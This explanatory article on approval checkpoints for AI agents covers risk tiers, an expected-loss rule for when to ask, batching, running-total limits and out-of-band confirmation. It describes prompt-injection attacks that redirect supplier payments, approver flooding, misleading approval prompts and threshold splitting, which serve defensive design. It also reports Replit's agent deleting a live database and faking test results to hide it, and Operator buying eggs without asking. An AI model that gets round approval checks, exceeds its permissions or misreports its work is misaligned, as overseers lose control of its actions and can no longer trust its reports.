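# Risk-tiered and out-of-band confirmation for high-impact AI agent actions

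## How approval requests work and how they are abused

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task by operating other software. For example, an agent can look up an overdue invoice, compare it with the order and pay it, whereas a chatbot can explain why it is overdue. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a nonprofit-backed online community that publishes free security guidance, describes agents as systems that plan their steps, remember earlier ones and use tools. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a payment service, mail server, database or command line.

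The model in an agent produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives its exact arguments, such as the payee, amount and account number for a payment. An ordinary program around the model then reads the call and runs it. In an approval request, the program holds the call before running it and asks a person, the approver, to allow or refuse it.

Companies want agents to pause for approval because agents make mistakes and outsiders can steer them. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence hidden in an email or invoice as a command. This attack, called prompt injection, complicates approval because an agent asking for permission may be following an attacker's instructions.

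### One request from proposal to execution

In a hypothetical example, a company's agent handles supplier invoices and performs 400 actions on a normal day.

| Action | Number a day | If one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading emails, invoices, orders and supplier records | 360 | Nothing in the books changes |
| Editing a record, such as an invoice's due date | 30 | A clerk can restore the old value |
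| Paying a supplier | 9 | The company has to try to get its money back |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | 1 | Every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account |

The payments and the bank change are high-impact actions, meaning that a wrong one does large or permanent harm. The bank change is easier to overlook because it moves no money itself, so a rule based only on amounts would let it through.

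Suppose now that an invoice for €8,400 arrives from a paper supplier.

1. The agent opens the email, the matching purchase order and the supplier's record. These are reads, and they run at once.
2. The agent writes a tool call to the payment service: this supplier, €8,400, the account on file, this invoice number.
3. The program that runs the agent's calls checks this one against the company's rules. One rule holds every payment for approval.
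4. A request appears on the screen of a clerk in the finance department. It may show the exact arguments, the agent's explanation of them, or both.
5. The clerk allows or refuses the payment.
6. If the clerk allows it, the program sends the call to the payment service and the money moves. If the clerk refuses, the agent receives the refusal as text, and either tries something else or stops.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found approval at runtime in 15 of them. The true number could be higher, because they worked mainly from public documentation. But only 5 of the 59 academic papers they surveyed propose an approval mechanism.

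The 15 systems differ in when they pause for approval and what they show the approver. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before each shell command. OpenAI's Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off working area, and asks only when an action would cross its boundary. Some products offer only yes or no, but more add an "always allow" button, which creates a standing grant, an approval that also covers later actions of the same kind. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver correct the arguments before saying yes. Wang and colleagues found displays ranging from "Allow this action?" with no further detail to a full comparison of a file before and after the change. The rarer kinds of request have the fullest displays, while the frequent command-by-command prompts usually show one raw line.

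### Too many requests

If the invoice company asked the clerk to approve all 400 actions, and each took one minute, approval would take six hours and forty minutes a day. The one change of bank details would be mixed in with the other requests. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more and more requests. Coding agents can cause it too, and Wang and colleagues note that a single job, such as reworking a program's login module, can set off dozens of prompts. Users usually respond by clicking "always allow", which permanently widens what the agent may do without asking, so a clerk who clicks it for payments on Tuesday will not be asked about Wednesday's payments.

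An attacker can also create the overload on purpose, which is called flooding. OWASP's guide lists it as threat T10, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", where the human in the loop is the approver. In the guide's example, an agent reads employees' expense claims and routes them for reimbursement. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent escalate thousands of low-priority approval requests, and the reviewers, by now approving out of habit, also approve high-value fraudulent transactions. The fraudulent claims need not be well disguised, because the reviewers may no longer have time to read the details.

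Overload from legitimate requests needs a slightly different defence from deliberate flooding. The invoice company could cut its 400 requests to 10 by asking only about payments and bank changes, which would be enough on a normal day. But a hijacked agent could propose 500 small payments, each of which would trigger a request. Sorting actions by consequence should therefore be combined with a limit on the number of requests.

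OWASP recommends both in Playbook 5, its set of countermeasures for threats to human reviewers. The playbook's preventive measures are:

- ranking the review queue by risk, using a trust score for the agent;
- letting low-risk actions through automatically and keeping people for high-impact ones;
- setting frequency thresholds for notifications and approval requests;
- spreading the work across several reviewers;
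- giving reviewers short AI-assisted explanations so that they can decide faster.

For oversight after a decision, OWASP advises keeping tamper-proof logs, tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent, and raising an alert when someone refuses a high-risk action but later allows it under suspicious conditions. The alert is useful because a hijacked agent can ask again after a refusal.

The playbook gives general directions, but it doesn't specify how many requests an hour are too many or how to compute the trust score. If the score is based on past conduct, it can also miss a new attack, because an agent that has behaved well for six months can still be manipulated by a poisoned invoice.

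### A misleading question

Even an approver with plenty of time can make the wrong decision if the request omits the essential fact. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction that leads an agent to propose changing the supplier's bank account. The clerk sees the request "Update supplier record to match latest invoice," which is accurate but doesn't mention the bank account. The clerk approves it, and the next payment goes to the attacker.

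OWASP describes nearly this case under threat T15, "Human Manipulation", which assumes that people grow less sceptical of an assistant they talk to every day, so an attacker who controls the assistant can exploit their trust. In the guide's scenario, injected text makes a company's AI assistant replace a supplier's real bank details with the attacker's, and the user relies on the answer and makes the wire transfer personally. An approval request for that transfer would have helped only if it had shown an account number taken from a source other than the assistant.

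The same concern appears as ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a ranking of risks that OWASP (2025) published in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. OWASP (2026) still maps its newer list, for language-model applications in general, to this one. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines ASI09 as abusing people's trust and their deference to authority to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by three of the project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, attributes it to confident, polished explanations that led operators to approve harmful actions.

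How often this happens is harder to establish. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the ten risks are not theoretical and cite a named incident for six of them, but not for ASI09. That entry rests on the judgement of many practitioners and a plausible mechanism, with some support from user research. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), for example, only 2.7% of users correctly identified deception by an agent.

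An agent can also give a false account without an attacker's involvement. OWASP cites Replit's coding agent, which deleted a real database and then produced false test results that concealed the loss. Anyone who judged that agent's next request by its own report would have relied on false information.

The OWASP community's advice conflicts on who should write the approval question. *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, the developer Velida's account of checking a personal health-data agent against ASI09, quotes the entry's nine guidelines. One is to separate preview from effect. While the preview is on screen, the system should block every call that would change something, and should show where the information came from and what side effects to expect. Another guideline calls for a plain-language summary of the risk and excludes "model-generated rationales". Playbook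 5, which dates from the same month, includes AI-assisted explanations. Playbook 5 and ASI09 can't both be followed without some qualification, because an explanation that speeds up a reviewer is also what ASI09 warns about.

The conflict is easy to settle for the invoice company. A fixed template can produce "Change the bank account of this supplier from the one ending 1234 to the one ending 9876" directly from the tool call, with no model involved. This is a trusted display, meaning an approval screen that trusted code builds from the call itself. The conflict is much harder to settle when the action is a long script. The raw text is exact, but Wang and colleagues point out that technical users can judge it while other people typically have to guess.

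### An answer channel the agent can reach

An approval is a message, such as a click, a reply or a database entry, that the program holding the tool call waits for. If the agent can produce that message, it can approve its own tool call, and the pause gives no protection. Suppose the invoice company sends its approval requests to the accounts mailbox, where the agent reads and writes mail. Even if the clerk is attentive and the question is exact, the company can't tell whether the clerk or the agent answered.

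OWASP comes closest to this under threat T16, which concerns the protocols agents use to work with one another. In one scenario, a malicious agent exploits missing checks in the consent step to carry out sensitive actions, such as data deletion, that no user meant to allow. In a scenario under T10, an attacker tampers with the interface between reviewer and agent so that critical information never reaches the reviewer.

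Playbook 5 offers little against either, since its measures mostly depend on the request and the answer arriving intact. For T16 itself, OWASP recommends strong authentication between agents, validation of their messages, and narrow limits on what one agent may delegate to another. These measures secure communication among agents but don't specify what route a person's answer should take.

### The proposed patterns and the rival view

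Each failure has its own remedy. Designers avoid sending too many requests by sorting actions into tiers, each with one treatment, such as run, notify, ask one person or ask two. They also batch requests and cap their number. They counter misleading questions by combining the trusted display with effect binding, which ties an approval to the exact action so that nobody can use it for a different one. They keep the agent away from the answer with out-of-band confirmation, which uses a separate channel that the agent can neither read nor respond on. They usually add a gateway, a service outside the agent's reach that holds the call until the answer comes.

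Dual approval requires two people to approve an irreversible action. It guards against one tired or dishonest approver, but it does much less against a misleading request, because two approvers who read the same incomplete description can both agree to it.

Other designers would rely less on approval and restrict what the agent can do. OWASP's Playbook 3 recommends running tools in a sandbox that is reset after each use, and granting access just in time and withdrawing it as soon as the job ends. Velida's health agent is an extreme case. Its twelve tools only read data, so it cannot propose an action that would alter a record. The Replit deletion also supports restricting access, since Wang and colleagues trace it to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task.

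Wang and colleagues nonetheless defend human review. They respond to the objection that it cannot scale by saying that designers should make it more efficient. They doubt that a second model can replace the person, because the injected text that misleads the first model may also mislead the second, and because some facts about what the user wants appear nowhere in the instructions. These are serious arguments, but their appeal to industry practice is weaker. They point out that 15 of 21 systems ask for approval, which shows that companies find the feature worth shipping but not that it prevents harm. Approval prompts are easy to build and leave the decision with the customer, and they also say that repeated prompts turn users into "OK-button machines".

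A sandbox protects only as far as somebody has configured it correctly, and some actions have to leave it. The invoice company uses its agent to make the nine payments, for example, so somebody must decide either on each payment or on the rule that allows it.

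## The case for asking only about high-consequence actions

When a rule decides which payments reach the clerk, much of the risk moves into the rule. Holding every payment would wear the clerk out, while holding none would leave the agent to act alone. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends tiers to avoid both problems. The agent should pause only where a person's judgement would change the outcome, and the approver should then get enough context to judge.

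OWASP also advises automating low-risk approvals. Its Playbook 3 lists actions that should always wait for a person: financial, medical and administrative functions, and running AI-written code with elevated privileges. AWS recommends human review for more actions. Its baseline lets read-only operations run, sends low-risk writes to one reviewer, and applies stricter approval to financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. On the invoice company's normal day, OWASP's advice would produce about 10 requests and AWS's 40, because AWS would also send the 30 low-risk record edits to a reviewer. Both recommendations rest on reasoning about tired reviewers, without measurements of how much a shorter list helps.

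### Building the tiers

AWS sets out most of the procedure, and other designs fill in the details.

1. The company lists every action the agent can propose. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, use eight classes for this: read, write, delete, send, pay, execute, network and administration. They built ASU (Agent Step-Up), a reference gateway for testing approval designs. ASU always asks about a tool that nobody has described to it, so a gap in the list leads to a question and not to a silent action.

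2. The company scores each action by the size of the harm and by how easily someone can undo it. The score belongs to the whole call, including its arguments. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on when a small language model should hand a step to a larger one, uses four tiers from R0 to R3. Searching a calendar is R0, saving an unsent draft is R1 and emailing an outsider is R2. The same tool can fall into different tiers, because a delete command with a narrow filter does far less damage than one with no filter.

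3. The gateway adds live signals when the call arrives. AWS lists frequency, time of day, source location and recent anomalies. ASU also checks whether the recipient is new and whether the amount is over a threshold. A payment at three in the morning to a supplier the company has never paid would score higher than the same amount sent to the paper supplier at noon.

4. The gateway assigns a tier. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an order for this. Rules that refuse come first and override everything else, rules that allow come second, and whatever is left goes to a person. As in ASU, an action that nobody foresaw ends up in front of the approver.

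5. The company sets a time limit on each request. If nobody answers, AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe default, which typically means blocking the action. If silence counted as consent, a hijacked agent would only have to ask when the office was empty.

6. The gateway logs the decision: who answered, when the request went out and when the answer came, what the operation was, and whether anyone escalated it. AWS also advises reading these logs for signs of fatigue and adjusting the thresholds. For example, a clerk who approves sixty payments in a row within three seconds each is probably getting too many of them.

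### When a request is worth its cost

The procedure leaves open where the threshold should sit. A short calculation gives a first answer. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong one runs. Without a request, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A request costs *a*, which is mostly the approver's time, and the approver catches a wrong action with probability *d*. The wrong actions that the approver misses still do their harm, so the expected cost with a request is *a* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Subtracting this from *p* × *L* leaves *p* × *L* × *d* − *a*. The company should therefore ask when

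*p* × *L* × *d* > *a*

Suppose a request costs $2 (*a*), which is three minutes of someone paid $40 an hour, and the approver catches 60% of wrong actions (*d*). If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong (*p*) and would lose $50,000, asking saves an expected 0.001 × $50,000 × 0.6 = $30, so the company should ask. If an action is wrong ten times as often but would lose only $5, asking saves an expected 0.01 × $5 × 0.6 = $0.03, so the company shouldn't ask. Asking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds *a* ÷ (*p* × *d*), which is about $3,333 for the first action.

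Choosing between acting and asking by expected value long predates today's agents. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted a calendar entry, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted the service and another if not. Plotted against the probability, each option's expected value is a straight line, and two points where the lines cross set the thresholds between doing nothing and asking, and between asking and acting.

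The rule above is the second of these thresholds, expressed in money. If the action is right, asking is worse than acting by *a*, the cost of the question. If the action is wrong, asking is better by *d* × *L* − *a*. Asking is therefore better on average when *p* × (*d* × *L* − *a*) > (1 − *p*) × *a*. The *p* × *a* terms cancel, leaving *p* × *L* × *d* > *a*.

Approval doesn't remove the whole loss, so Horvitz's other threshold also has a counterpart. With *d* at 0.6, the approver misses four wrong actions in ten, so the $50,000 action still carries an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.4 × $50,000 = $20, plus $2 for the request. If the company gains less than about $22 from having the agent do it, the agent shouldn't do it even with approval, which is the reason for a tier of actions that are refused outright.

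When LookOut guessed wrong, it opened an unwanted calendar window, and it learned its probabilities from about 1,000 sample messages. An agent under attack can do more harm, and its probabilities can't be learned from ordinary samples in the same way. The one-in-a-thousand figure may describe honest mistakes, but an attacker chooses which action goes wrong, so *p* for that action can be close to 1. Live signals, such as whether a payee is new, help the company estimate *p*. A $300 payment to a familiar supplier gives 0.001 × $300 × 0.6 = $0.18, so the company shouldn't ask. If the payee is new and the company puts the chance of error or fraud at 5%, the same payment gives $9, so it should ask.

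The rule also treats *d* as fixed, although approval fatigue lowers it. A request about a $5 edit takes three minutes of the clerk's time and can also weaken the check on the next large payment. Because the rule leaves out this effect, following it alone leads to slightly too many requests.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this effect with an approver who worked through sessions of ten tasks and became more likely to say yes with every prompt, while an attacker tried to get a harmful action through. The attack succeeded in 62% of sessions with no confirmation requests, 35% when the approver was asked about everything, and 31% when asked only about amounts and new payees. The gap between the last two is small, and the order of the policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue. Of the 31 points, 25 came from actions that the policy allowed without a prompt and only 6 from anything else.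 In this model, selective asking mostly solved the problem of the tired approver, and most of the remaining risk came from actions the approver was never asked about.

### The invoice company's tiers

The table applies the rule to the invoice company's 400 daily actions. It uses the same assumptions in euros: a request costs €2, the approver catches 60% of wrong actions, and one payment or bank change in a thousand is wrong. It also assumes that six of the nine daily payments go to known suppliers and are below €3,333.

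| Action | Number a day | *p* × *L* × *d* | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading emails, invoices, orders and supplier records | 360 | About €0 | Run |
| Editing a due date or similar field | 30 | 0.01 × €5 × 0.6 = €0.03 | Run, and list in a daily notice |
| Paying a known supplier less than €3,333 | 6 | Under €2 | Run, up to a cumulative limit |
| Paying a known supplier more, such as €8,400 | 3 | 0.001 × €8,400 × 0.6 = €5.04 | Ask one person |
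| Changing a supplier's bank details | 1 | 0.001 × €50,000 × 0.6 = €30 | Ask, under the strictest approval |

The clerk now gets four requests a day. The €50,000 figure for the bank change is the amount the company might send to the wrong account before anyone notices.

The daily notice for edits is a middle tier, in which the agent acts first and a person hears about it afterwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) uses the same three tiers of automatic approval, notification and required approval. A notice is less disruptive than a request because nobody has to wait for it. It is useful only if someone can still reverse the action after reading it, so it suits changes to due dates much better than payments.

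Live signals can move any row to a higher tier. A payment to a new supplier goes to the clerk whatever its size. Reading is no longer harmless if the agent asks to export every supplier record at once, because that could give an outsider the company's bank and price data.

### What current products ask about

Risk tiers in commercial products vary widely, and few are based on a calculation of expected loss. Wang and colleagues found two ways that systems decide when to ask for confirmation. Some, including the coding tool Cursor, estimate risk and ask when it exceeds a threshold. Others, including Claude Code, let the user write rules for what to allow, ask about or refuse. Cursor lets administrators choose among four responses: allow, warn, require step-up (an extra proof of identity) and deny.

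OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow everything. An action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, such as sending a message, deleting a file, changing security settings or buying something. ChatGPT may refuse some requests without showing a prompt. The standard account-wide menu leaves out "allow everything", but the setting may be available for individual apps. LookOut's users could also set their own thresholds for asking and acting, and people differ in how much a needless question bothers them. But a user who picks "allow low-risk actions" relies on OpenAI's judgement of what is low-risk.

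Operator, OpenAI's earlier web-browsing agent, had a simpler scheme in which it should ask for approval before "any significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted by the technology news site Futurism. OpenAI also trained Operator to decline some sensitive tasks, such as banking transactions. ChatGPT's later agent mode kept both tiers. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, it asks before purchases and emails, and OpenAI trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

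A tier that exists only in a model's training depends on the model behaving as trained. AARP reports that Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, although purchases were in the tier that required it to ask first. A gateway that holds every purchase would have stopped the order regardless of what the model did.

OpenAI's newer personal agents, called Dots, can schedule meetings, arrange travel and handle other workplace tasks (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). When they buy something through ChatGPT Wallet, every purchase requires a security check, and the agent never receives the card number (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Users review the items and the total, choose a card and approve with a check such as a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI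 agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time.

The wallet has no low-value tier, so a $5 purchase gets the same check as a $500 one. Under the rule above, that is too many checks. It may still be sensible for a new product, because nobody yet has good figures for how often these agents buy the wrong thing, and a low threshold adds little work while a person makes only a few purchases a day. The same threshold would work poorly for the invoice company's agent, which acts hundreds of times a day.

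*SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, decides whether to ask for consent based on where a tool operates. Tools that work inside the agent's own environment, such as its memory and workspace, run without asking. Every call to an outside tool, including file operations and requests to other services, needs consent. This rule is easy to enforce because the company that builds the agent knows which tools are its own. But a tool's location is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. The user must approve opening a harmless file but not a write to the agent's memory, even though a false memory can steer the agent's later actions. Kodathala and colleagues included an unwanted memory write among their test attacks, and it succeeded against every approval design they tried because the policy let such writes run without a request.

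### Whether harm or reversibility should decide

*SemaClaw* avoids having to decide whether an action's size or its permanence matters more. Most other schemes have to make that decision, because some actions are small but permanent and others are large but easy to undo.

The argument for reversibility is that a person's attention is most useful before an action that nobody can undo. A clerk can correct a wrong due date next week, so asking beforehand gains little. A company can also often tell from how its software works whether an action is reversible, but it usually has to guess the size of a loss.

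*POLAR* (2026) shows how far rules can take this. It labels the ways in which one tool can undo another and turns each label into a score between 0 and 1:

- If an exact inverse exists, the action gets the label's full weight.
- If the company can only compensate for the action, the score falls by the share it loses. With a full weight of 1, a booking that the hotel refunds minus a 10% fee would score 0.9.
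- If an undo works only within some bound, the action gets full weight while the bound holds and 0 afterwards, so the gateway has to check at the moment of the call.
- If the action uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, it scores 0.

The opposing argument is that permanent actions are often trivial. Nobody can unsend an email thanking a supplier for an invoice, so under a strict reading of reversibility the clerk would have to approve every one. *POLAR* scores outside effects 0 whether the message is a thank-you note or the company's whole customer list. Asking about everything that scores 0 would bring back the flood of requests that tiers are meant to prevent.

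Reversible actions can also do great harm. A clerk can easily undo a change to a supplier's bank details by typing the old number back in, but that doesn't recover the payments sent in the meantime. A technical test of reversibility would therefore exempt the most dangerous action on the invoice company's list from confirmation.

Many schemes consider both an action's reversibility and its effects. Huang and Zhou classify actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they do if wrong. *Do I Need the Cloud?* uses reversibility and the breadth of the effect, and OpenAI's help page mentions outside effects and difficulty of undoing. A designer who uses both properties must still decide what happens when they indicate different levels of risk.

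The expected-loss rule offers a way to combine them, by treating reversibility as part of *L*. Let *H* be the harm if nobody corrects the action, *r* the chance that someone notices and reverses it in time, and *c* the cost of reversing it. Then

*L* = (1 − *r*) × *H* + *r* × *c*

For the thank-you email, *r* is 0, but *H* is almost nothing, so *L* is also almost nothing. For the bank change, *H* is €50,000 and *c* might be €20. If the company finds out only when suppliers complain, *r* might be 0.2, which makes *L* about €40,000. The rule then gives €24, which is more than the €2 cost of a request, so the agent should ask the clerk. If the company instead phones every supplier on the day its details change, before any payment goes out, and catches 95% of wrong changes, *L* is about €2,500. The rule then gives €1.51, slightly less than the request costs, so the request is no longer worthwhile.

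So the chance that someone will undo the action in time matters more than whether the software allows it. The calculation also shows that checking afterwards can replace some requests. I would still have the company ask about bank changes, since the 95% is an assumption and not asking would avoid only one request a day. The result would be different for an action that happens two hundred times a day.

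Huang and Zhou point out that a classification that is too coarse blocks safe actions, while one that is too fine is burdensome to maintain. The invoice company can sensibly estimate *H* and *r* for four or five kinds of action, but probably not for four hundred. Out-of-date estimates would be worse than a simple list.

### Whether a model may do the sorting

A language model is an obvious candidate for assigning each call to a tier because it can read the context. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a model to choose one of three outcomes for each proposed call: execute, ask a person, or refuse. Under its instructions, the model can let a call run if the task or earlier observations already settle details such as the recipient and the amount. It must ask if a safety-critical detail is missing, if the authority for the action is hearsay, or if several objects fit the description.

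A fixed rule usually can't detect that an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose the clerk tells the agent to pay the Müller invoice and the company has two suppliers called Müller. Both are known payees, and both invoices are for less than €3,333. The rule allows either payment, while a model can notice the ambiguity and ask which supplier the clerk meant. This is an advantage, and honest mistakes of this sort may well be more common than attacks.

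AWS objects that such a model can read the same hostile text as the agent. A poisoned invoice that tricks the agent into making a payment might also lead the classifier to treat the payment as routine. AWS therefore wants deterministic logic, meaning fixed rules that always give the same result for the same input, to make the final decision. The argument resembles Wang and colleagues' doubt about substituting a second model for a person, but it is stronger here because a misled classifier can keep a bad action from being reviewed at all.

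OWASP's position conflicts with this less than it seems to. Its "AI trust scoring" orders the review queue by risk, so an inaccurate score delays a dangerous request but doesn't remove it from the queue. Playbook 3 conflicts more directly, because it recommends using real-time risk scores to limit tool use when anomalous behaviour is detected. OWASP doesn't say whether a model or a set of rules should compute those scores.

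Defenders of model-based sorting can reply that the danger depends on what the model reads. *POLAR* compares its rules with a model that sees only the tool's name and arguments and answers "reversible" or "irreversible". Such a model never reads the invoice. Kodathala and colleagues also found that language models acting as approvers caught far more attacks when they read a card built from the call than when they read the agent's description of it. The reply is good but incomplete, because the agent writes the arguments, and a free-text field such as a payment reference can carry hostile text. Hiding the invoice also removes the context that made the model useful, so the classifier could no longer tell which Müller the clerk meant.

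An attacker can't persuade a rule to change its threshold, but one who learns the threshold can stay under it. A rule may also depend on information the agent controls. For example, ASU's policy can require confirmation more often when an agent acts without a user's instruction, but the gateway relies on the agent to report whether the user gave one. Kodathala and colleagues do not count this trigger as a defence. Where possible, a gateway should take its signals from its own records, such as the list of past payees.

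AWS allows a compromise in which a model gives an optional assessment and a deterministic layer checks it again. In the safest version, the model can raise a call's tier but never lower it. An attacker who manipulates the model then can't move a call below the tier the rules assigned, and if the model detects an ambiguity, the clerk gets a question that the rules would have missed. *SAFETY SENTRY* instead lets its model use remembered preferences to turn a question into an automatic action in borderline cases. Its instructions forbid this for missing details, broken chains of authority and irreversible high-impact actions, but that protection depends on the model following them, whereas a gateway can enforce the same limit in ordinary code.

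A model that can only raise tiers can still do damage by raising too many. If it sends a fifth of the company's 360 daily reads to the clerk, the clerk gets 72 more requests a day, and the benefit of tiering is gone. The company would have to track which of the model's extra questions lead to a refusal or a correction, and drop the kinds that never do.

### Why tiers need a cumulative limit

Every threshold so far applies to one action at a time, so an €8,400 payment needs the clerk's approval but three payments of €2,800 need none. A hijacked agent could exploit this to transfer out a large sum without triggering an approval request. An agent that hasn't been hijacked can also do this by mistake, for example by paying the same invoice again after each error message.

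Kodathala and colleagues call this threshold splitting. ASU defends against it with a running total. In the default policy, the gateway counts all of a user's actions other than reads and requires a fresh approval once the total passes five actions or $200 within 600 seconds. A standing grant can't satisfy this requirement. In scripted tests where a compromised agent split a payment, the attack always succeeded without the running total and never succeeded with it. This is expected, since the limit counts exactly the behaviour that made up the attack, but it confirms that the gateway enforces the limit. It also confirms that exact approval of each action didn't help, because no single action triggered a request.

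The same weakness turned up in the Agent Payments Protocol, a payment standard published by Google. A user can sign a mandate that lets an agent spend up to a budget. Kodathala and colleagues found that the budget limits total spending only if the company using the protocol records and adds up past payments. Otherwise, two payments that are each within the budget both go through, even when together they exceed it.

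European payment law has used running totals for years. The European Commission's 2018 technical standards require strong authentication for most electronic payments, but exempt remote payments of up to €30. The exemption ends once the payer has spent €100 or made five such payments since the last full check, depending on which count the payment provider uses. Another exemption covers payments that the provider's own analysis rates as low-risk, up to a ceiling that depends on the provider's fraud rate. For cards, a rate of at most 0.13% allows exempt payments up to €100, and a rate of at most 0.01% allows up to €500. This fits the expected-loss rule, in which the threshold for asking rises as *p* falls. These figures are from the 2018 text, and the EU has since moved to replace the directive behind the standards, so a company should check them against current law.

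An agent's operator could apply the second idea by starting with low thresholds and raising them as the agent's error rate becomes known. That rate would have to come from audited outcomes, because a rate based on rejections would look low if approvers had stopped reading the requests.

ASU's limit of $200 in 600 seconds would still let an agent spend up to $28,800 a day by spending $200 in every window, so a company also needs a daily cap. The limit of five actions, on the other hand, can be too strict. If the invoice company's agent corrected its 30 due dates together, it would hit the limit on the sixth, and the clerk would be answering questions about €5 edits again. Separate totals for payments and edits would avoid this. For the six small payments, the company might allow €6,000 a day in total and €3,300 to any one supplier, and send anything above either figure to the clerk.

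## The case for batching requests and limiting their number

Tiers reduce the invoice company clerk's approval requests to four a day, but some jobs still produce many in a row. On the last working day of the month, the agent might propose 40 payments above the €3,333 threshold. At three minutes each, approving them would take the clerk two hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that asking about every action is already under strain, and that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

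A company can merge an agent's confirmation requests into a few, or cap how many the agent may send. Merging mostly helps when the agent is working as intended, while a cap mainly defends against a hijacked agent.

### A digest with a way to undo

The invoice company's daily notice of 30 record edits can serve as a digest with undo if each line shows the invoice, its old and new due dates, and a button that restores the old date. The gateway should write these lines from its own log, not from the agent's description of its edits.

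*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends steering agents towards reversible actions, such as writing drafts or moving files to a recycle bin. This makes more of the agent's work suitable for a digest. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends checkpoints and rollback so that developers can undo unwanted effects instead of having to catch every problem beforehand.

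An approver who reads about a change in a digest can't stop a mistake beforehand. If the agent wrongly moves a due date from Friday to next month and the clerk reads about it on Monday, the payment is already late. Payments, bank changes, emails that contain company data and deletions without a backup should all stay out of the digest. So should edits that trigger other actions, such as a new due date that puts an invoice into tonight's automatic payment run. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that when an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the person has been notified but has no control.

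A digest also depends on somebody reading it, because it reduces expected loss by raising *r*, the chance that someone notices a mistake and reverses it in time. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but impactful errors when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. A list of 30 changed dates, with the largest changes first, should be easier to check than a list of every step the agent took to change them. The company could estimate *r* by planting a few wrong dates each month and counting how many the clerk restores.

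*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) proposes a variant for reversible actions. The action runs after a short countdown unless the user cancels it, and the user can still undo it afterwards. Because the action goes ahead if the user does nothing, a countdown suits only actions that the company would have been willing to run without asking.

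### One approval for a whole plan

A person can also approve a set of steps before any of them runs. Wang and colleagues describe three versions. IsolateGPT, a research system, bundles related actions into one decision but keeps each one visible. ACE, another research design, asks for one decision on an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan, and again when the finished code is ready to go into the project.

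The plan's level of detail matters a great deal. For the month-end payments, a bundled list would show 40 lines, each with a payee, an account and an amount, followed by the total. An abstract plan might say only "Pay all invoices due this month". The clerk could judge whether that goal is sensible but couldn't see that one account number is wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in the arguments.

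A laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) plans and runs experiments on an instrument. It uses the detailed version, and one sign-off covers a whole series of experiments.

1. The agent proposes a plan that names the sample wells it may touch, the objective, the number of injections it may use and the method.
2. If the user has specified a custom method, software checks it against the instrument's requirements before the approval panel appears, so the user never has to consider one that cannot run.
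3. The user approves or denies the plan. Until the user approves, the agent can submit nothing to the instrument. After a denial the plan remains a draft, which the agent can revise and propose again.
4. After approval, software checks each submission against the plan without asking again.

The fourth step is essential because the agent keeps reading new material after the user has approved. A poisoned email could hijack the invoice company's agent halfway through the 40 payments, and the approved list protects the company only if the gateway checks each payment against it. A payment that differs from its line on the list should go to the clerk as a new request.

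A plan submitted for batch approval should exclude steps whose arguments are not yet known and any action in the strictest tier. A clerk approving a payment list, for example, might not notice changed bank details on line 23.

User studies moderately support plan approval. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. This fits the month-end example, where settling the plan rules out misunderstandings about the goal but doesn't help the clerk spot a wrong account during the run. No strategy received the best participant ratings on every measure.

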